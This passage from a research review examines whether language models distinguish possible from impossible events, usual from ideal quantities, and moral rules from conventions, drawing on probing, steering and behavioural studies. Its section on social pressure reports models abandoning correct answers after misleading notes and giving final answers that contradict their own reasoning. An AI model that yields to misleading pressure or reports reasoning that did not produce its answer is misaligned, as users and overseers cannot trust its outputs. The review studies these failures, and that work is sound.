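The results also depend on how acceptability is measured. Abassy and colleagues asked the same six models how acceptable statements were, and also computed the probability each model assigned to the property after the noun. The models' answers correlated with people's ratings at .51 to .84, and the probabilities at only .39 to .46. Some of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 in the older study may come from measuring GPT-2 indirectly and asking GPT-4 directly.

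A principled property is not a necessary one. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, and a plane that has lost its wings in a crash is still a plane. The "because" question also doesn't separate nature from convention. "Because they are bishops, bishops move diagonally" sounds as true as the sentence about wings, even though players could abolish the rule. A model that passes this test has learned which properties people regard as part of what a thing is, and for a chess piece or a banknote those properties are entirely conventional.

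### Freezers and sighs

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of event descriptions, each with four versions. For example, chilling a drink is probable using ice, improbable using snow, impossible using fire and inconceivable using yesterday. Impossible events break a law of nature, but one can imagine them happening in a world with other laws. Inconceivable descriptions combine words in a way that describes nothing in any world.

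People sorted the descriptions roughly as intended. They agreed with the researchers' label for 96% of the probable events and 83% of the inconceivable ones, but for only 55% of the improbable and 63% of the impossible ones. A second group rated how likely each event was, from 0 to 100. The averages were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable, 5.0 for impossible and 4.2 for inconceivable. The ratings for impossible and inconceivable events did not differ reliably, although people have little trouble telling baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) from baking one inside a sigh (inconceivable). People therefore don't make this distinction simply by judging how likely the events are.

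Hu, Sosa and Ullman then measured the surprisal of each ending in three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3. Surprisal is the same quantity as the training loss, here averaged over the tokens of the ending, so a high value means that the model assigned the words low probability. In every model, surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. These were base models, so post-training cannot explain the result.

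Counting strings cannot explain it either. The researchers ran the same test on a program that predicts the next word from how often sequences occur in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, and it did not separate any two of the four categories. People hardly ever write about cakes baked in freezers or in sighs, so a program that only counts has almost nothing to compare. A neural network has to work from what people write about freezers, cakes and sighs in other sentences. For events, at least, base models evidently predict text they have never seen, which is what a general category is useful for.

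### When related words mislead

Surprisal works less well when the wrong answer fits the topic. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 base models on pairs such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "brake". The first is unlikely but possible. The second is impossible, although brakes have more to do with cars than explorers do. On pairs like this, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half of the time. Smaller models often did better than larger ones.

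The hidden states distinguish the two sentences much better than the probabilities do. Lepori and colleagues built their directions from the 70 sets of events that Hu, Sosa and Ullman wrote. For each of the six pairs of categories, they averaged the differences between the hidden states at the final full stop of paired sentences, such as one about a cake baked inside an oven and one about a cake baked inside a freezer. To choose the layer, they built the direction from four fifths of the pairs, tested it on the remaining fifth, and kept the layer where it did best.

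The more telling test used sentences from other studies, which describe things that are impossible or inconceivable for different reasons. One collection includes biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings, and another has lifeless objects doing what only living beings can do. Across models with at least two billion parameters, the directions distinguished every pair of categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. They also worked on the kind of pair that Michaelov and colleagues' models had failed on, such as research funded by a traveler and research funded by a microscope, where sentence probability was systematically wrong. Lepori and colleagues call these sentences inconceivable, while Michaelov and colleagues call them impossible.

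Models with fewer than two billion parameters gave mixed results. In these models, sentence probability separated probable from inconceivable events better than the directions did, perhaps because a small model has no single direction that covers both abstract nouns in the wrong place and objects that behave like people. The two-billion threshold is rough. Lepori and colleagues tested eleven models, and four of the six below it were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and learned from far less text than its successors. Age and training data could therefore account for some of the apparent effect of size.

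### The order in which the distinctions appear

To see when a model learns these distinctions, Hu, Sosa and Ullman measured surprisal at ten checkpoints of OLMo-7B, ranging from 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training. The model first separated ungrammatical endings ("chilling a drink using onto") from the rest. The gap between improbable and impossible events opened later than the gaps between probable and improbable events and between impossible and inconceivable ones.

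Lepori and colleagues found much the same order with their directions in a successor model, OLMo-2-7B. The model first separated inconceivable events from the others, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The same order appeared from smaller to larger models and from earlier to later layers. Young children also tend to call improbable events impossible and learn the difference as they grow up, but children and language models get their information in such different ways that the resemblance may mean little.

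The last distinction, between improbable and impossible events, is the most relevant to contingency, and its late arrival is interesting. An improbable event could still happen, unlike an impossible one, so a model needs more than a measure of how unusual events are to separate the two. It also has to represent, in some form, that snow would work and fire would not.

The directions in the fully trained models also reflect how much people doubt particular cases. In one study, every adult thought a person could stay awake for five hours, 53% thought so for five days, and 5% for five years. Lepori and colleagues fitted two statistical models to such judgments. The one that used the directions gave probabilities of 0.94, 0.67 and 0.25 that a person would judge these cases possible, while the one that used sentence probability gave 0.59, 0.63 and 0.60.

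These results don't show that a model uses the directions when it writes. Lepori and colleagues tried steering Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B on 30 unfinished sentences. Gemma normally continued "Someone measured the furniture using a" with a tape measure, a ruler or a laser level. When they added five times the "impossible" direction, its continuations included a telescope and a microscope. With the "inconceivable" direction, they included "word" and "team". Steering failed in other cases. For example, when they pushed Llama towards the inconceivable, it still wrote that someone hit the ball with a hammer, a bat or a club.

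As an overall measure, the researchers computed how surprising the steered text was to the same model without steering. As they had predicted, text steered in the improbable direction was the least surprising, followed by the impossible and then the inconceivable. But almost any strong push makes a model write odd things, and some of the output was garbled web code. The researchers compared steering only with no steering, whereas Abassy and colleagues compared it with a random push of the same strength. The "inconceivable" direction may also be the longest of the three, in which case multiplying each by five would disturb the model most along that one.

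### From impossible events to necessary truths

The denial of a necessary claim is impossible, so it might seem that a model with a good sense of the impossible already has what it needs. It would only have to check the denial of each claim. The trouble is that a denial can fail in several ways:

| Claim | Denial | Does the denial break a law of nature? | Is it a contradiction? | Could people make it true by agreeing to? |
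|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at 100 °C at sea level | Water boils at 50 °C at sea level | Yes | No | No |
| Seven is prime | Seven is not prime | No law of nature is involved | Yes | No |
| The Earth has one moon | The Earth has two moons | No | No | No |
| Bishops move diagonally | Bishops do not move diagonally | No | No | Yes |

The "impossible" events in both studies break laws of nature, so a direction built from them corresponds to the question in the third column. If it carried over from events to general claims, it would class the boiling point of water as something that must be so, although it is contingent in the wider sense. It might not apply to claims about prime numbers. The "inconceivable" events do not help with those claims, because "Seven is not prime" is a well-formed sentence about the right sort of object, even though it cannot be true.

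Likelihood ratings also fail to separate true claims that must be so from those that merely happen to be so. People rated impossible and inconceivable events the same, near zero, and they would presumably rate "Seven is prime" and "The Earth has one moon" the same, near 100. A model may assign both claims equal confidence without representing that only the second could have been false.

Contradictions test this more directly. In *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), an exploratory single-author study, Gemma 3 4B classified 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. Lee derived them from 17 well-known cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and gave each case a coherent counterpart, such as a square drawn inside a circle. The model chose the right label 55.3% of the time. It called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes,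 including half of the plain contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. When Lee scored only whether it separated coherent statements from the others, its accuracy was 82.4%, but a model that called nothing coherent would have scored 80%.

A probe on the hidden states did better, separating coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (chance is 0.5) on cases outside its training data. Probes given only the words or the length of the statements reached 0.54 at most. This suggests that the hidden states contain information about whether a statement is contradictory even when the model gives the wrong label. But the model was post-trained, and Lee did not intervene on what the probe had found. Lee also wrote every coherent statement specifically as a counterpart, so the probe may have picked up a side effect of how Lee wrote them. The set also has no category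 for statements that must be true, so a model could detect every contradiction in it and still not distinguish a necessary truth, such as "Every square has four sides", from one that happens to be true, such as "Every square in this drawing is red".

### What the rules forbid

The studies of events have no counterpart to the table's last column, on what people could change by agreement. Moving a bishop straight up the board is physically easy, but whether it is possible in chess depends on the rules. A scale from probable to inconceivable has no place for an event that is physically possible but ruled out by a convention.

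The test by Michaelov and colleagues includes an accidental example, a sentence in which an explorer issues a parking ticket. They count it as possible, since an explorer can fill in a form and leave it under a windscreen wiper. But unless the town has given him the authority, the form does not count as a parking ticket (in Searle's terms, the X does not count as a Y). In the other sentence a brake issues the ticket, which a piece of metal cannot do. A model that gave both sentences a low probability might be responding to either the legal obstacle or the physical one, but the test treats only the physical one as an obstacle.

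Some studies do test models under a changed convention. Hu, Sosa and Ullman mention a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that language models did poorly on uncommon variants of familiar tasks. One variant was a version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from 1. Python normally starts at 0, which is a convention, since some other languages start at 1. Poor results on such a task show that a model has trouble working under the new rule, but the model may still know that the old rule could change. Someone who has used one keyboard layout for twenty years may know that the order of the letters is arbitrary and still make mistakes on a different layout.

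## Whether models keep the usual apart from the ideal

What most people do does not settle what they ought to do. How much television people watch is a natural fact, whereas "People should watch less television" is a normative claim. The word "normal" can mix the two. A doctor who tells a patient, "You drink more than a normal amount," may mean more than other people drink, more than is good for the patient, or a bit of both. A model trained on such writing might learn one quantity that mixes the usual with the ideal, instead of two separate quantities.

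### What people call normal

In *Normality* (2017), Bear and Knobe chose 20 quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, and asked 92 people about them. About a third of the participants estimated the average, a third gave the ideal, and a third gave the normal amount. For hours of television a day, the mean answers were 4.00 for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount. The normal amount lay between the other two for 14 of the 20 quantities, about twice as many as expected by chance. Both the average and the ideal helped to predict the normal amount, the average about twice as strongly (0.70 against 0.33). One exception to the pattern was how late a doctor runs, for which participants put the ideal at 4 minutes, the average at 17.8 and the normal delay at 18.5.

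People have had years to form opinions about television, so Bear and Knobe also taught 302 participants about an invented hunting tool called a "stagnar". Each participant saw pictures of 100 stagnars of different lengths, each shown for one second with a grade for how well it worked. The grade depended on how close the stagnar was to an ideal length, which the researchers had picked at random for that participant. Some participants saw mostly short stagnars, and others saw mostly long ones. Afterwards, one group adjusted a slider to show a normal stagnar, and the other an average one.

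The lengths that people called normal followed both the average (coefficient 0.23) and the ideal (0.32), although the two together explained only 15% of the variation. When people had to show an average stagnar, their answers followed the average more closely (0.50) and moved slightly away from the ideal (−0.17). So the participants still knew the average, and mixed in the ideal only when asked what was normal.

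### A hobby called glubbing

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, proposed that something similar happens when a language model picks one value out of many possible ones. On their theory, the pick depends on a descriptive component, which is how statistically likely each value is, and a prescriptive component, which is an implicit standard of what is ideal or desirable. To measure the second, they asked a model in separate prompts for the average A, the ideal I and a sample S, and computed

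α = (A − S) × sign(A − I).

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample lies on the same side of the average as the ideal. Dividing α by the distance between A and I normalises it, so that it is 0 for a sample at the average and 1 for a sample at the ideal.

In one experiment, GPT-4 played a doctor who estimates recovery times. For abdominal pain with cramping, bloating and changed bowel habits, it gave an average of 3.7 weeks, an ideal of 2.2 and a sample of 2.5. The sample was therefore 1.2 weeks below the average (α), which is 0.8 of the 1.5-week gap between the average and the ideal (the normalised shift). The sample was on the ideal side of the average for 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, but many of the shifts were much smaller. For chest pain with shortness of breath, the average was 12.5 weeks and the ideal and the sample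 were both 12, a difference that may only be due to rounding.

The most convincing experiment resembles the one with stagnars. Sivaprasad and colleagues told GPT-4 about an invented hobby, "glubbing", and listed the hours that 100 people spend on it, with a grade for each. The hours came from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. In one version, more hours earned better grades, and doctors recommended glubbing as much as possible. In another, fewer hours earned better grades, and doctors warned of serious health risks. In a control version, the best grades went to people near the mean. The researchers ran each version a hundred times, and got these mean answers:

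| Best grades go to | Average that GPT-4 reported | Sample that GPT-4 picked |
|---|---|---|
| High hours | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Low hours | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Hours near the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 |

The samples moved towards the ideal by 1.8 hours in the first version and 8.5 in the second, or 0.12 and 0.57 standard deviations. With random grades or no grades, they did not shift significantly.

The size of the effect depends on the wording. When the researchers added "Make sure the sample follows the distribution", the shifts were 2.8 hours upwards and 2.1 downwards, far less than the earlier 8.5 hours. Perhaps GPT-4, after being given doctors' advice, had partly interpreted the original request to "pick a sample number to represent glubbing hours" as a request for a sensible number. Not every model behaved as the theory predicts. Mixtral-8x7B picked 54.2 on average when high hours were ideal,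 but 46.9 when low hours were ideal, which was still above the 45.2 it reported as the average.

### Five hundred real quantities

For real quantities, the model has to rely on what it has already learned about the average and the ideal. Sivaprasad and colleagues report testing 15 models (their results table lists 14) on 500 such quantities from ten domains, including fitness, politics and tourism. They excluded failed prompts and quantities whose average and ideal were equal, which left 444 for GPT-4. GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side of the average for 304 of these, or 68%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

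Five Llama models were tested before and after post-training, the most important comparison for judging what text alone can teach. The table shows how often the sample fell on the ideal side.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

Every base model except the smallest was significantly above 50%. Post-training increased the share in all five pairs, but in four of them the base model was already at least half as far above 50% as the post-trained model. Taken at face value, this means that models get much of the pull towards the ideal from predicting text. That would fit what we know about people, who blend the usual with the ideal when they say "normal" and presumably also do so in writing.

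However, the percentages may be misleading, because the measure counts any sample on the ideal side of the average, however far it overshoots the ideal. In a smaller run on 40 everyday quantities, with the randomness in GPT-4's output turned off, every sample was between 2 and 4. For calories in a day, GPT-4 gave an average of 2,500, an ideal of 2,000 and a sample of 4, so it was evidently not answering the question. Yet 23 of the 32 scorable samples were on the ideal side, because the list consists mostly of things people do more than they should, and for these a very low number counts as being on the ideal side. If answers like these got into the results for the 500 quantities, the percentages in the table are too high.

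Similar answers also undermine the conclusion by Sivaprasad and colleagues that GPT-4's values do not match people's. They base it on a correlation of −0.02 between GPT-4's normalised shifts and those of human participants, but a sample of 3.7 calories produces a normalised shift of about 6, which does not reflect values. When asked directly for ideals, GPT-4 was often just stricter than people. It gave 0% as the ideal share of high-school students who drink, while people's answers averaged 13.7%.

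The shape of the real distributions may also matter. A few drivers collect many parking tickets, so the average is higher than the typical driver's number. A model that answered with the typical driver's number would fall below the average, on the same side as the ideal, even if its answer had nothing to do with parking tickets being bad. This can't explain the glubbing results, because those hours were spread evenly around the mean.

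### One blurred quantity or two sharp ones

If models do shift their samples towards the ideal, one explanation is that a model has learned only a blend of what is usual and what is good, without ever separating them. The other is that it has learned both separately and combines them when it produces an answer. The shift would be evidence against the model having learned the difference between descriptive and normative claims only if the first explanation is right.

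The answers favour the second explanation. GPT-4 reported an average of 45 hours of glubbing no matter how many hours earned the best grades. Similarly, people who had to show an average stagnar were not drawn towards the ideal one. In another test, GPT-4 rated descriptions of people and things on scales from 0 to 7. It gave a high-school teacher who inspires all her students 1 for being average, 7 for ideal and 6.5 for prototypical. It could not have rated her so differently on the first two scales if it had merged the usual with the ideal.

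However, the prompt about glubbing contained all 100 numbers, so GPT-4 could have calculated the average only when asked for it. Its answer therefore doesn't show that it had the average available while picking a sample. For real quantities, the average a model reports may itself be skewed towards the ideal, and comparing the model only with its own answers would not reveal this.

Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, combined gendered words with occupations in simple sentences and tested ten models in English, French and Norwegian. They compared the models' preferences with official figures from four countries and with an ideal in which women and men hold equal shares of each occupation. Such scores show which standard a model is closer to, but not why. If women hold 90% of the jobs in an occupation and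 a model's preferences imply 70%, the model may be leaning towards equality or may just know little about the occupation.

For people, there is at least a formula for how the two quantities might combine. Sivaprasad and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Bear and others taught 1,200 participants about an invented activity and asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind. The model that fitted best makes the probability of a number x proportional to

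p(x) × exp(v(x)),

where p(x) is how common x is and v(x) is how good it is. If p is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each extra hour adds the same amount k to the value, the product is another bell curve. Its mean is μ + kσ², but its standard deviation is still σ. A language model that combined the two quantities in this way would give samples that had moved towards the ideal but were as spread out as before.

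GPT-3.5's samples had a standard deviation of between 4 and 6 hours in all three versions of the glubbing experiment, compared with 15 for the hours in the prompt. The samples look more like repeated guesses at one representative number than draws from a shifted distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this kind of sampling failure to post-training and finds it in the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities. This could explain why the guesses bunch together, but not why they centred on 37 hours when low hours were ideal and on 47 when high hours were. It also wouldn't explain any shift in base models, which haven't had post-training.

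A model may also combine the quantities differently depending on how it interprets the question. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* found that several models drifted towards a fair answer when a question about the real world no longer contained the word "likely", which would fit this explanation.

### What to look for in the hidden states

To tell reliably whether a model represents the average and the ideal separately or only a blend of the two, researchers would have to examine its hidden state just before it picks a sample. Suppose a model's samples lie a quarter of the way from the average to the ideal. It will pick about 40 hours both for a hobby with an average of 50 and an ideal of 10 and for a hobby where both are 40. If the hidden state contains only the blend, the two hobbies should look the same, and no probe could recover their different averages. If it contains both quantities,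 one probe should recover the averages, 50 and 40, and another the ideals, 10 and 40. Researchers should request the sample without using the words "average" or "ideal" in the prompt.

A model may not use all the information that a probe can read from its hidden state, so the researchers would also have to steer the model. If the model combines the average and the ideal to produce its sample, pushing the hidden state towards a higher value of either one should raise the sample without changing the probe's reading of the other.

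Sivaprasad and colleagues did not make this measurement. They accessed all their models through an interface that returns only text, and left studying representations to future research. Abassy and colleagues held prevalence constant while looking for a direction for "characteristic", and one could similarly hold the average constant to look for a direction for the ideal. Other researchers have found a direction that separates good from bad across several kinds of judgment, but a model could represent that watching less television is better without representing how much would be ideal.

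## Whether models' answers separate moral rules from conventions

People can accept two rules for different reasons. Most adults think children should not hit each other at school or come to school in pyjamas. If the headteacher announced a pyjama day, these adults would stop objecting to pyjamas, but they would be appalled if the headteacher allowed hitting for a day.

In the 1970s, Elliot Turiel turned this contrast into a test that small children can take. His teacher Lawrence Kohlberg thought that young children see all rules alike, and call an act wrong because adults are likely to punish it. Turiel suspected that they tell moral rules from conventions much earlier. He and his colleagues told children a short story, for example about a child who pushes another off a swing, and then asked questions of this kind:

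- Is it wrong?
- Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if the school had no rule against it?
- Would it be wrong at another school, in another country or at another time?
- Why is it wrong?

The researcher counts a child's judgment as moral if the child says the act would be wrong anywhere, even if the teacher allowed it, and as conventional if the child says that whether it is wrong depends on the place and what the teacher allows.

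The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the early results an overwhelming victory for Turiel over Kohlberg. By their fourth birthday, most children said that hitting, stealing and breaking other people's things would be wrong anywhere, no matter who allowed it, usually because somebody gets hurt. They also thought it was wrong to chew gum in class or call the teacher by her first name, but only if there was a rule against it. They explained these rules by what people expect, what the teacher says or who gets punished.

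### Whippings and spankings

Nearly all the harmful acts in these studies were schoolyard acts. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, point out that researchers asked about such acts even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. Kelly and colleagues asked 1,635 adults online about harsher cases. Each participant read two versions of one story and said whether the act was OK in each. For six of the nine stories, the versions differed in whether an authority had prohibited the act.

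| Act | Said it was OK when not prohibited | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Everyone answered both versions, so at least 39% of those who read about the spanking must have changed their answer when the rule changed. Distance also mattered, though less for slavery, which 11% called OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% called OK in the American South.

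These numbers are evidence against the claim that people treat all harmful acts as wrong regardless of authority. But in four of the six rows, most people still condemned the act when nothing prohibited it. The question also doesn't separate harm from disobedience, so a participant who says it isn't OK for a sergeant to abuse trainees against orders may be objecting to either. Permission can change the act as well, because commandos who know that rough interrogations are part of the course have in a sense agreed to them. In most of the scenarios, the answers depended on which version people read first, and Kelly and colleagues did not know how to interpret this.

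Defenders of Turiel have replied in two main ways. Victor Kumar argues that the features of a moral judgment only need to occur together usually, so a few exceptions don't refute Turiel's view. Edward Royzman and his colleagues attribute some of the odd answers to poor reasoning. They asked people about a culture whose members had all agreed that wearing pyjamas to work was fine. Those who scored worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that it would still be wrong there. Perhaps they had trouble imagining the case and instead reported what they think of wearing pyjamas to work in their own country.

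Researchers have also long disputed how culture affects these answers. Richard Shweder found that devout Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar gave moral-type answers about a son who eats chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel replied that they believed the meal would deny the father's soul salvation, so they thought it had a victim, whereas Americans did not. This explains the chicken case, but in more recent studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues, participants gave moral-type answers about many acts even when they said, in response to a direct question, that no one was harmed.

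Turiel's questions are hard to use as a test for language models because there are no agreed answers to the difficult cases. A model that approved of spanking wherever the law allows it would fail by Turiel's standard, but 44% of Kelly and colleagues' participants would agree with it. The answers to the schoolyard cases are clearer, but those cases have been textbook examples for decades, so a model's training data may include the answers.

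### Moral norms as ordinary norms

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that moral norms are distinguished mainly by how people talk about them and how deeply people have absorbed them. Their theory starts from conventions, which they define as patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. Some conventions are patterns of sanctioning, in which people approve of some behaviour and disapprove of other behaviour. A norm exists where such a pattern holds among strangers across a whole community.

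On this theory, calling something moral is itself a sanction. The speaker says that the community approves of it, which makes listeners more likely to do it. She also claims that the norm is important enough to override others and that it applies widely, perhaps to everyone. This would explain why people use moral language for the rules they are least willing to suspend.

It leaves open why those rules feel unconditional. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which people follow without being able to state them precisely. Practice gradually turns explicit norms into implicit ones. When norms conflict in private, people usually follow the moral norms they have absorbed most deeply, and so, according to the theory, they come to see those norms as binding whatever others expect.

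Deep absorption can't be enough to make people treat a norm as moral. How far apart people sit when they talk is one of the paper's own examples of an implicit norm, and few norms are more automatic. Yet Americans don't think the Japanese are wrong to sit farther apart. The theory also needs to explain why people moralise some norms, such as those against hurting others, but not norms about seating distance. Leibo and colleagues allow that societies may need norms that limit harm in order to survive, but they take no position on whether such norms are universal moral truths. The theory also has trouble with reformers. Someone who says that slavery is wrong in a slave-owning society usually knows that her community approves of it, so she can hardly be asserting that her community disapproves.

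The two theories have different implications for a learner that has only text. In Turiel's account, a child who sees someone pushed off a swing connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself, and infers that people ought not to push. A language model has at most descriptions of pain. If Leibo and colleagues are right, the difference between moral and other norms lies largely in how people talk, praise and punish, and much of this gets into writing. They also model human decisions on the way a language model continues a text. If a base model passed Turiel's test, that would be some evidence that a learner can acquire the pattern of answers without feeling anything, though not that children acquire it that way.

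A limited search found no study that asks a language model, base or post-trained, Turiel's questions. Liga and colleagues used his distinction between moral rules and conventions to build controls for their tests of models' internals, but they did not ask models his questions about whether an act would still be wrong if it were permitted or done somewhere else. The closest evidence comes from studies that ask models how wrong an act is.

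### Ketchup and rotary phones

Several of these studies use a set of short scenes that Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. Most of the scenes describe moral violations, such as a teenager laughing at an amputee. Others describe only a breach of a social norm, such as a man putting ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. People rated the social-norm scenes 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

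Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested 16 of the social-norm scenes on Delphi, a system that other researchers had built to predict people's moral judgments. Delphi labeled 11 of them "wrong", including the one about ketchup. This may be a failure to tell morals from taste, or "wrong" may only mean against table manners. We can't tell which without a follow-up question about a restaurant where everyone does it.

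Newer models mostly don't make this mistake. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six companies rate all 116 scenes on the same scale. Most rated the social-norm scenes at about 0 on average. The xAI (Grok) and Meta (Llama) models rated them at least as severely as people did, but people's ratings were so low that these models weren't necessarily severe. All the models were assistants rather than base models, and Kirgis says that the study can't show whether such differences come from pretraining or from later training.

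The scenes are also a poor match for Turiel's conventions. In one, someone uses an old rotary phone and refuses to buy a new one, which is eccentric but breaks no rule. The children in Turiel's studies thought that chewing gum in class was wrong, but that a teacher could make it acceptable by allowing it. A model that rates the phone scene 0 and the amputee scene 3 can tell odd behaviour from cruelty, but it may not have learned that some wrongs depend on a rule.

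Even with better scenes, a single rating would mix how serious a wrong is with what kind of wrong it is. Turning up to a funeral in a swimming costume is a serious breach of convention, and it could be rated worse than a small moral wrong such as taking a classmate's pencil. The same problem may affect the research on children. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported that children stopped separating the two domains when the moral and conventional acts seemed equally serious. This is only one paper, but it suggests that anyone testing a model should first match the acts for seriousness.

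### Pressure from experts and majorities

Turiel asked whether an authority can make an act right. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) examined a similar-sounding question, whether models change their answers when given a note that experts or most people favour one option. They tested nine models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-4o families on 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. The moral questions and their "correct" answers came from ETHICS, a widely used collection of labelled moral scenarios.

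Each note could point towards the labelled answer or away from it. The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of right answers that a model abandons after a misleading note. The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after a helpful one. Kim and Flanigan divide the second by the first:

A = BCR / HCR

An A above 1 means helpful notes work better than misleading ones. The table gives averages over the nine models for the most strongly worded notes.

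| Questions | Right before any note | HCR | BCR | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models' responses to social pressure depend on its direction for factual questions but not for moral ones. The factual average covers values from 0.75 for Qwen3-14B to 3.26 for GPT-4o, and three of the nine models were below 1. A more basic problem is that the models answered about half of the moral questions correctly before they saw any note, which is the rate expected from chance.

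Both rates concern notes that recommend the option the model did not choose. After a right answer, such a note is misleading, and after a wrong answer it is helpful. So

HCR = P(switch | first answer matches the label, note favours the other option)

BCR = P(switch | first answer differs from the label, note favours the other option).

If the labels are unrelated to how the model answers, the "right" and "wrong" answers are two random samples of its answers. The two probabilities are then equal and A is 1, whatever determines when the model gives way.

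Suppose a model is sure of half of its answers and unsure of the other half. A note favouring the other option makes it switch 10% of the time when it is sure and 64% of the time when it is unsure. If the labels "right" and "wrong" are unrelated to its answers, it will switch 37% of the time after either kind of answer. Suppose the same model also answers factual questions, and is right 90% of the time when it is sure and 50% of the time when it is unsure. Most of its wrong answers are then unsure ones, so it switches from right answers 29% of the time (HCR) and from wrong answers 55% of the time (BCR), which makes A 1.9. In both cases, switching depends only on how sure the model is, and not on whether the note is helpful. The gap between 1.58 and 1.04 could therefore arise even if models handle pressure about facts and morals in the same way.

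An accuracy of 50% could mean that the labels were unrelated to the answers, or that models were reliably right on some moral topics and reliably wrong on others. Another of Kim and Flanigan's checks makes the first explanation likely. They repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer. By the counts they report, the models' factual answers matched the labels 78% of the time, up from 69%, while their moral answers matched 51% of the time, up from 50%. One would expect models' shared answers to match labels that reflect ordinary moral opinion more often, or at least clearly less often. An error in converting the scenarios into two-choice questions would produce such numbers, but Kim and Flanigan take the low accuracy as a sign that models lack a stable moral reference point.

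Switching doesn't depend on the labels. Averaged over right and wrong answers, the models switched under pressure in roughly 34% of factual cases and 37% of moral ones. When their first answer matched the label and they were very confident in it, seven of the models switched 41% of the time on moral questions and 19% of the time on factual ones. Kim and Flanigan call this comparison exploratory.

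None of this would show that models treat morality as a matter of authority in Turiel's sense. A note that experts consider an act wrong is testimony, and someone may defer to it because she thinks the experts noticed a harm she overlooked. A teacher's permission, by contrast, is supposed to change the rule itself. A model could therefore defer to experts on every ethical question and still classify hitting as wrong even when a teacher permits it.

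### Verdicts and grounds

If someone put Turiel's questions to a base model and it answered like a four-year-old, its verdicts would match people's. But Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that predicting human moral judgments and reasoning well about morals are separate abilities. They draw a comparison with mathematics, where many people believe that multiplying always makes a number bigger, so a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would make the same mistake.

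The same gap can exist where people's judgments are right. A model may have learned that "still wrong" follows stories about hitting and "fine, then" follows stories about pyjamas, without connecting either answer to the victim's pain. Turiel's last question asks for a reason, but the answer is limited evidence of that connection, because people usually write "it hurts" after "hitting is wrong because". In the dispute about the son who ate chicken, the verdict depended on a belief about what would happen to his father. Someone who understands the reason for that verdict will expect it to change if the belief changes.

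To test more than verdicts, Kilov and colleagues asked six models and a group of people which features of a situation matter morally, how much and why, and what else they would need to know. Other people then compared the responses in pairs. With 12 scenarios from published studies, no model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of these tasks. GPT-4o had the largest lead at picking out the relevant features, equivalent to winning about 58% of its comparisons with human responses. Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new scenarios that avoided morally loaded words and included irrelevant detail. On these, several models did significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant features. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the reversal suggests that the earlier scenarios made the task easier by including little irrelevant detail.

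The raters in this method judged how good the written reasons looked, but those reasons may not be what produced the model's answer. Kim and Flanigan had a model classify 250 cases in which models were asked to reason briefly about a factual question and then followed a misleading note. In about 35% of these cases, the reasoning reached the correct conclusion but the final answer contradicted it.

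## What moral, conventional and other judgments share inside the network

Kim and Flanigan's models sometimes reasoned to one answer and then gave another, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out what produces a verdict. Activation patching can identify the attention heads that influence whether a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". But those heads could be responding to the moral subject matter, to the need to judge somebody's conduct, or to the word "morally".

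Liga and colleagues designed their study to tell the three possibilities apart:

- If the heads respond to moral content, they should do more for a theft than for a rude remark, with or without the word "morally" in the prompt.
- If they respond to normative judgment of any kind, they should do as much for manners or prudence as for morals, and less when nobody's conduct is in question.
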